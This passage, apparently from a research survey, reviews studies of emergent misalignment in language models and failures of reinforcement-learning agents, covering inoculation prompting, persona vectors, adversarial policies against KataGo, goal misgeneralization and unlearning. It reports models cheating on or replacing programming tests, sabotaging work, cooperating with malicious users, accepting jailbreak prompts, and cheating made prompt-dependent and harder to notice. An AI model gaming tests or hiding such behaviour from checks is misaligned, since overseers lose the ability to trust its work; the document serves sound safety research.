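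Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful examples by behaving worse in general or in contexts like those of the examples. The earlier calculation, with a shared term and a term for each condition, shows why mixing harmless chats with insecure code favours the second. The chats lower the shared term, while the insecure code keeps raising the term for coding contexts.

On some individual questions, conditional misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, a pattern the averages don't show. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that less harmful data always means less misalignment under a given cue.

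### Harmless training afterwards

Training on harmless data after the harmful data worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chats. After 10,000 chats, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41 per cent with the coding prompt. The original GPT-4o's rate with the same prompt was zero.

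The 0.41 per cent corresponds to about 10 answers out of 2,400, and the researchers stress how rare these answers are. Training on enough harmless data after the harmful data may remove most of the misalignment, even under cues that resemble the harmful data. One likely reason is that the second stage does not reward bad behaviour in coding contexts, whereas training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data continues to reward it.

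But a weak response to one cue doesn't show how much of the suppressed behaviour remains in the weights. The researchers did not retrain these models on insecure code to see how quickly the misalignment returned. In the wrapper experiments, a model that rarely wrote plot twists after suppression relearned them faster than a control model.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that requests or excuses the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers English questions in English. Anthropic's alignment blog describes applying the same method to models that cheat on programming tests, by including an instruction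 to cheat in every training prompt.

As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses between one good and one bad answer and is trained to imitate the bad one. The update to the bad answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that answer. If p is 0.05 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, adding the instruction lowers 1 − p from 0.95 to 0.1, so the initial update is about a tenth as large. The model has less to learn, so less can spread to other contexts. But because it learns with the instruction present, the instruction can become a cue for the bad answer.

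Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models behaved much better without that prompt, but some other system prompts brought misalignment back at rates of up to 31 per cent. Even a prompt that called the model "maximally truth-seeking" had some effect. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. These two controls serve as the matched agent and show that the prompts alone did not create the behaviour.

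In another experiment, researchers trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in this format said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1 per cent of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the nine models where inoculation had worked gave his name nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the prompt produced the behaviour more reliably than ordinary training had.

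A prompt with the opposite meaning, telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the Hitler persona back. The models seem to have responded partly to the prompt's form or subject, since a prompt that worked only as evidence about which character is speaking should have made Hitler less likely. A request to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but produced the persona 90 per cent of the time in others, although the models differed only in the random seed of their training. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very close to the training prompt.

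Part of inoculation's benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, whatever it says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that training with an arbitrary prompt can make a behaviour depend on that prompt being present. This could also make inoculation suppress behaviours that developers want to keep. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts requesting the bad behaviour reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation cut the misalignment rate from about 7 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent, and some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was used in testing. Inoculation therefore seems to do more than make the behaviour depend on a prompt, although it often does that too.

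### Training on a model's own answers and reasoning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model had written, but reinforcement learning at companies usually uses the model's own answers and written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the two differences separately.

The first experiment used a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful answers to everything else. One copy of GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers and another on answers from Qwen3-32B, an open model. Under the same prompt, the first copy gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6 per cent of the time and the second 21.6 per cent. The copy trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. In a similar experiment, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1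 but not Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning in the training data also made the inoculation prompt less likely to bring back misalignment. The rate was 18.4 per cent when DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers alone, and 3.1 per cent when the other model's reasoning was included. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as a longer and more specific inoculation prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was only 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left its empty markers in place.

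*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports another partial remedy, in which mixing the model's statements about itself into inoculated training reduced the spread of misalignment to related prompts.

### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

If prompts with the opposite meaning can bring back the behaviour, a prompt's meaning is a poor guide to its risk. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked instead at how the model processes the prompt. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt, and 48.1 per cent of the time with the prompt used in training.

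Some of the 48.1 per cent may be simple obedience, because the prompt openly asks for malice. Less direct prompts, such as one asking for unusual tips, also raised the rate. To compare many prompts, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, the activations at one layer just before it starts to answer. They averaged the hidden states for all the inoculated training examples to get a reference, μ, and measured how close the state h for each test prompt came to it:

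cos(h, μ) = h·μ / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For comparison, the researchers used a separate language model to measure how similar the text of each test prompt was to the inoculation prompt. They used rank correlation to check how well each measure ranked the prompts by the amount of suppressed behaviour they brought back. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

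| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals experiment shows why similarity of wording can be a misleading guide to behaviour. An instruction not to use capitals is worded much like an instruction to use them, while a request for a public announcement shares few words with either but might well lead to capitals. The comparison favoured the hidden-state measure, because the researchers chose the layer with the strongest correlation and the text measure had no such setting to tune.

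The result is only correlational. A prompt that asks for reckless advice might move the hidden state towards the reference μ but produce the reckless advice through some other mechanism. To test whether the hidden state causes the behaviour, researchers could take a prompt that has no effect, push the hidden state towards μ while the model runs, and see whether misalignment rises. Kwon and colleagues did not run this test. Their measure also requires the inoculated training data and access to the model's activations, which an outside evaluator may not have.

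Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked the slightly different question of why some behaviours stay tied to their training prompt while others spread. They trained 120 models, using 15 system prompts and four behaviours. To measure how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its prompt, they subtracted its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. This difference tended to be larger when the model's hidden states under the training prompt were far from its hidden states with no system prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two models.

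They then changed that distance. Before teaching a model to cheat on programming tests under a "playful mentor" prompt, they used unrelated web text to train it to respond under that prompt as it would with no system prompt. The difference fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, so the cheating spread to other prompts. The same kind of training on two unrelated prompts did not reliably have this effect. This supports the idea that a model's internal representation of a prompt helps determine where a learned behaviour appears.

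Their explanation also accounts for a trade-off. A behaviour learned under an unusual prompt does less harm in everyday use than one learned under an ordinary prompt, but developers are more likely to miss it because it appears less often in ordinary tests.

### Reward hacking that survives corrective training

People supplied the bad examples in the experiments with insecure code, but in reinforcement learning a model can produce them itself by finding a flaw in the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom describe that study's procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The model first learned about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents (invented articles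 that resemble web pages). Anthropic then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training programme where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

Anthropic then gave the model safety training that rewarded the answers people prefer, mostly using chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task with tools. That is far more than the 0.41 per cent left after 10,000 harmless chats. The two studies used different models, training methods and tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Both results fit the view that corrective training works best in contexts like those it covers.

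When the training prompt described the hacks as acceptable, a method called inoculation, the model still learned to use them, but its wider misalignment was 75 to 90 per cent lower. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to use inoculation when it trains Claude. They also point out that the tests left out the inoculation prompt, so the results don't show how the model would behave if a similar prompt appeared in use. Inoculation did not prevent the misalignment in a variant where the model imitated edited recordings instead of learning from its own attempts.

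Two attempts to reproduce these results with open models had conflicting outcomes. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs, misalignment averaged 4 to 6 per cent across the tests, and much of that came from a few tests, including one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. The effect of inoculation was unclear, and the highest misalignment rates on two tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts.

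In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass them only by cheating. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Inoculated models cheated just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

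Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the protection in advance by training the model on 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no protection. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will affect the model.

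In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in nearly 100 per cent of attempts with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and is not "deeply internalized". This also means that anyone who restores the prompt can bring back the cheating.

Zhao and colleagues got a less complete separation when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on problems where it could replace the tests with its own. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems the model solved under the programmer prompt. Before this training, the model solved 38 per cent and never cheated.

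| Training method | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, no system prompt | Cheating, prompt forbids it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| KL penalty with no system prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 44.2% |

The last method penalises the model for changing how it behaves when it has no system prompt. It prevented nearly all the cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy, probably because the penalty stopped the model from trying the trick often enough to learn it.

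In supervised fine-tuning, where the examples demonstrate the cheating, a similar penalty had the opposite effect under the training prompt. Qwen3-4B cheated about 69 per cent of the time under every prompt without the penalty, but 74 per cent of the time under the training prompt and 11 per cent elsewhere with it. The penalty made the cheating depend on the prompt, and therefore harder to notice.

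### Old characters or newly learned behaviour

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user designs to make a model break the rules its developers trained it to follow. It can work on a model that has had no harmful fine-tuning. The original Qwen3-4B accepted none of a set of harmful requests by default, but accepted 76.1 per cent when Zhao and colleagues added a system prompt that told it to. The model may have been following an instruction, as its developers had trained it to do, or the prompt may have elicited a hostile character learned in pretraining. The persona selection model predicts that language models retain such characters from pretraining.

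Researchers can look for them with persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. They find an "evil" vector, for example, by applying the averaging method described earlier to evil and harmless answers. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits in saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They found usable vectors within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vectors continued to change during pretraining, but adding the early ones to the finished assistant's activations still made it more evil, sycophantic or impolite.

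The finished assistant had therefore kept directions that formed long before its safety training. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, early vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training. The study didn't test whether harmful fine-tuning uses the same directions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned matching versions on good advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, to find which features had become more active in the harmful versions. These included features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to ignore the rules.

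Strengthening one of these features in a model trained on good advice produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent from harmful fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected by hand had this effect, and randomly chosen features had almost none. Weakening the right feature in a model fine-tuned on harmful data could reduce its rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. The models trained on good advice had never seen the harmful data, so their ability to produce misaligned answers must have come from earlier training.

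Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning on harmful data depends on particular directions in a model's activations to produce misaligned answers. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to identify a small set of directions. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the chosen directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

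There are two reasons for caution. Nadaf took the directions from a finished assistant, so they could have formed in post-training. The model with those directions removed also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the harmful data, so it may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned little from that data.

Other results complicate the simple account that fine-tuning reselects an old character. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5 towards a misaligned persona when it trained a small set of added weights, but away from that persona when it changed all the weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages about villains and domination strongly activated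 the harmful features. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The assistant may therefore adopt harmful behaviour only if fine-tuning presents it as an assistant's response.

It is easier to trace where a model learned to link a cue to a behaviour than where it learned the behaviour itself. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented word that marked a "quarantine" setting, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that word in the prompt. Afterwards, prompts that mentioned quarantine without using the invented word increased misalignment, though the same prompts had made no difference before the fine-tuning. Likewise, nothing in pretraining would teach a model to give harmful advice when a prompt mentions a fishing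 trip. Fine-tuning most likely taught these models new cues for behaviour they could already largely produce.

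## Can situations, opponents or steering bring back a mode in reinforcement-learning agents?

Reinforcement-learning agents can also pass ordinary tests and then fail badly against an unusual opponent or in an unusual level. In the language-model experiments, researchers had trained in a behaviour and then suppressed it, so they could recognise it when it returned. The best-known failures of game-playing agents did not follow such training, and most of them have a cause other than the return of a suppressed behaviour.

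### Three causes of a sudden failure

Suppose the racing agent no longer circles the checkpoint, and a rival parks sideways across the track. The agent may spin off because it lacks the skill to get round a parked car. It may pursue the wrong goal. If a parked safety car always marked the finish line in training, the agent might drive skilfully up to the rival and stop there. Or it may start circling the checkpoint again. Only the return to circling is re-elicitation, because the agent learned to circle earlier, training made circling rare, and the parked car brought it back.

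Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the title phrase for agents that keep their skills in a new environment but apply them to the wrong goal. To distinguish this from a failure of skill, they take the path τ that an agent follows and compare two explanations of it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

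The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is its probability if the agent is following a rule that doesn't aim at any reward. In both, η is the prior weight of each possibility. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also can't distinguish a wrong goal from a retained mode, because circling a checkpoint is goal-directed too. Telling them apart requires the agent's training history and a comparison with a matched agent that never learned to circle.

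### Opponents that make simulated robots fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents that control simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The runner had learned by self-play over at least 680 million steps, while the new blocker trained for only 20 million. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights.

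The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's movements from the runner by always showing it the blocker in the same starting position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the new blocker, though it did worse than before against the ordinary one.

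So the runner could still run, but it couldn't keep running when its opponent moved in certain ways. Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The new blocker also pushed the runner's activations further from their normal range than the random one did.

This is a skill gap. An untrained runner falls over too, but falling is clumsiness and not a mode that it once learned.

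Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained only against this opponent lost its ability to play against the ordinary one. A runner retrained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. The researchers then trained fresh blockers against the retrained runners. These blockers won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. They also beat the original runner, so this second weakness existed before the retraining.

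### How KataGo loses to a weak player

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and a few dozen visits per move can be enough for superhuman play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary made KataGo end the game too early, and adding a simple rule stopped this attack completely. Their second adversary, trained against the patched program, exploits a deeper weakness by leading KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group.

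Training the second adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

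From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. A version from May 2023, using only 32 visits, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, because the weakness might have come from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

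| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Gets the defender to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
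| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the long-ring attack won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But each defended program still lost often to an attacker trained against it.

KataGo lost ring-shaped groups because it misjudged them, and it had never learned to lose them as a way of earning reward. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn to recognise easily. The history still resembles re-elicitation, because training seemed to cure the weakness and new inputs brought it back.

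The transformer program is a rough control because it learned only from its own games, with no special training on rings. It still lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played it. A skill gap common to separately trained networks explains the losses without any retained mode. Forgetting doesn't explain them, because with a modest amount of search each retrained version of KataGo still usually beat all the earlier attackers.

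### Agents that run past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers replaced the wall at the end with one it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. This suggests that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right.

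A useful intermediate step can also become a wrong goal. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training in mazes with fewer keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect surplus keys in mazes with more keys than chests.

More varied training largely prevents the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information.

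These agents competently pursue the wrong goal, but running right is not a retained mode, because training rewarded it throughout and nobody had tried to suppress it.

### Steering a mouse through a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71 per cent of these mazes and tended to head towards the corner in the rest. Three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82 per cent accuracy. The network had therefore learned two behaviours,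 and the layout of the maze helps determine which one it follows.

The researchers then looked for the cheese in the network's activations. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activations where the cheese was. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

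To measure this, Mini and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all n steps on the path to a target square and took the nth root, which gives a typical probability per step. In small mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all squares when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to steer to.

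They also used the difference method described earlier, subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

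Steering may have changed what the network detected rather than which goal it pursued. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese. A high activation in a cheese-tracking channel could also make the network behave as if it had detected cheese that wasn't there. Similarly, a steered agent that returns to an exploit may be responding normally to something that isn't there.

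The maze network comes closest of these cases to switching on a learned mode in an agent that started from random weights. It isn't re-elicitation, because nobody had trained the mouse to stop going to the corner. Researchers could add that step by retraining the network with cheese placed all over the maze until trips to the corner became rare. They could then add the corner vector to the retrained network and to a matched network trained with scattered cheese from the start. If only the retrained mouse went to the corner, that would be evidence of a retained mode.

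### High scores learned from weak opponents

A return-conditioned agent imitates episodes that reached the requested score. In a game, some of those episodes scored well only because the opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which the agent chooses one of two actions and its opponent replies. Either action can earn 6 points if the reply is poor. Against the best reply, one action earns 0 and the other earns 1. Data from random play contain 6-point episodes for both actions, so asking a decision transformer for 6 points does not lead it to avoid the worse one.

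Asking for a lower score doesn't always help. A second game has three actions, whose worst results are −15, −6 and 1 points. An agent asked for 1 point often picked the action that can lose 6 points, because that action had also earned 1 point in some recorded episodes.

Tang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent reaches its target if the new opponent plays as opponents did in the episodes that matched that target. The guarantee does not hold against stronger opponents. Their method replaces each recorded score with an estimate of what the agent would have earned against the best reply found in the data. They tested it on Connect Four, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The opponents played a set share of their moves perfectly and the rest at random.

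| Share of perfect moves | Decision transformer | With worst-case scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

This correction can be too optimistic when chance is involved. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) describe a gamble that, if the opponent replies well, earns 5 points with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, for an average of 6. Two other actions always earn 8. The earlier method can still favour the gamble because it doesn't account for how rarely the 15 points occur. Their new method averages over chance outcomes and did better, though they tested it only in five small invented games.

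These losses are skill gaps too. The agent keeps doing what worked against weak opponents, and it no longer works.

However, an opponent could in principle genuinely re-elicit a mode in such an agent by changing its condition. The remaining target falls only as the agent earns points, so an opponent who denies it points keeps the target high. Suppose a user asks the racing agent for 80 points over two laps, and a rival holds it to 10 on the first. The agent then needs 70 points on the second lap. If the only recorded laps worth 70 points cut across the spectator area, the agent will cut across it too. If safety training had made that behaviour rare at ordinary targets, the rival would have brought it back without access to z. Neither study tested this.

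An opponent's play can select a learned exploit in Simplex NeuPL agents, but their developers wanted them to use those exploits and never trained them to stop.

### Would one returning mode bring others with it?

If the racing agent started circling the checkpoint again, it might also start ramming its rivals. Emergent misalignment spreads similarly in language models.

*The persona selection model* attributes this spread to links in human writing, where a person who hides flaws in someone's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. An agent trained from scratch on a game has no human text to learn such links from. Marks and colleagues argue that its agency is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction that AI researchers use as an image for alien motives behind a friendly mask.

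If they are right, a mode switch in such an agent won't follow human ideas of good and bad character. But it could still spread in other ways, such as through shared layers. Training that brings back circling changes weights that ramming may also depend on, and by the gradient formula given earlier, this could make ramming more or less likely, or have no effect on it.

Behaviours could also become linked because they were rewarded together in training. Suppose the stewards punish nothing in a tenth of training races, and the agent rams rivals and cuts corners in exactly those races. A single internal signal for "no penalties" could then control both behaviours, and anything that raised the signal would bring back both. Now suppose a second agent does each just as often, but the races in which it rams and the races in which it cuts corners are chosen independently. When it rams, the chance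 that it also cuts corners is 10 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the first agent, so nothing in training would favour a common signal.

A game-playing network could reuse one signal for several exploits, and part of the argument for personas supports this possibility. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse mechanisms that a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. They therefore think post-training is more likely to adapt existing personas than to build new agency, though they are unsure how far this will hold as post-training grows.

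Existing experiments give some indirect evidence that changes in these agents stay narrow. Training KataGo against one kind of ring often failed to protect it against another that people find just as easy to handle. In CoinRun, the agent's actions and its critic's estimates pointed to different goals. In the maze, adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects, as if the two goals had separate controls. But the runner that practised against one blocker got worse against another, so training for one situation can affect others. None of these studies examined two unsafe behaviours that had been rewarded together.

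A direct test could start with the two racing agents just described, one that practised ramming and corner-cutting together and one that practised them separately. A third agent would also practise them separately, but would start from a network pretrained on human text. Researchers would train all three to drive safely until both behaviours were rare. They would then reward ramming alone, on tracks with no corners to cut, and check whether corner-cutting returned elsewhere. The possible explanations predict different results:

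| What links the behaviours | Practised together | Practised separately | Practised separately, after text pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays rare | Stays rare | Stays rare |
| Shared layers | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| Practice in the same races | Returns | Stays rare | Stays rare |
| Human ideas of character | Stays rare | Stays rare | Returns |

More than one explanation could be true, so researchers would need to measure the size of each effect. They would also need matched agents that had never learned to cut corners, because a reward for ramming might teach aggressive driving in general. Measuring a harmless skill, such as making pit stops, would show whether the new training had simply disrupted the network. Researchers could repeat the test with steering by adding a direction for ramming and checking whether the agents cut corners.

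None of the studies of game-playing agents makes this comparison. The pretrained robot policies from the forgetting experiments could be a starting point for the third agent, although a persona learned from text might have little effect on how a robot moves. Marks and colleagues suggest that language models could become less persona-like if they train on tasks far from human experience, such as reading industrial sensors or running many factories at once. They did not find that their model predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

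They also describe a mixed case, in which post-training teaches a language model a simple routing mechanism that picks whichever persona earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning would then have produced the mechanism, but switching personas could still change many behaviours at once.

If practicing exploits in the same races turns out to link them, developers should record which ones were rewarded together in training. Then, if one came back, developers would know which others to test for first.

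## Can an unsafe mode be removed, and how would anyone know?

Ideally, developers who know which exploits an agent practised would remove them. They can edit the finished network, train a new network to copy its good behaviour, confine the exploits during training to parts of the network that they later delete, or keep the agent from learning the exploits at all. Editing usually takes the least work, but the evidence that it removes the exploits is the weakest.

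### Unlearning in a finished network

Unlearning methods take a trained network and train it to do badly on unwanted material while still training it on the rest. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods on small language models. They tried to remove Korean from models that could handle English and Korean, and multiplication and division from models that could do arithmetic. The methods suppressed most of the unwanted skill, but a little further training brought it back.

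As a stricter target, the researchers then trained a second model on English alone and taught the bilingual model to reproduce its outputs on both English and Korean text until the two nearly agreed. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically on a set of inputs even though only one retains the skill, and sampling their outputs on those inputs won't show which.

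Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, try to remove a way of behaving instead of a subject, which is closer to removing a mode. They call a persona inaccessible if the model barely expresses it under any prompt that requests it, on any question where it could appear. They find a direction for an unwanted persona with the averaging method described earlier, by comparing it with a desirable persona on the same questions. They then retrain the weights so that a request for the unwanted persona no longer moves the activations along this direction, while the rest of the activations stay close to those for the desirable persona.

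The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after. All scores run from 0 to 100. A forgetting score of 100 means a second language model detected no trace of the persona. General skill is the average score on four standard tests.

| Persona | Forgetting | Quality of answers | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
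| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 68.7 → 64.3 |

When another model rewrote each standard prompt five times and the researchers kept the worst answer, forgetting fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. The definition also covers only prompts, so a model could meet it and still regain the persona after a little training.

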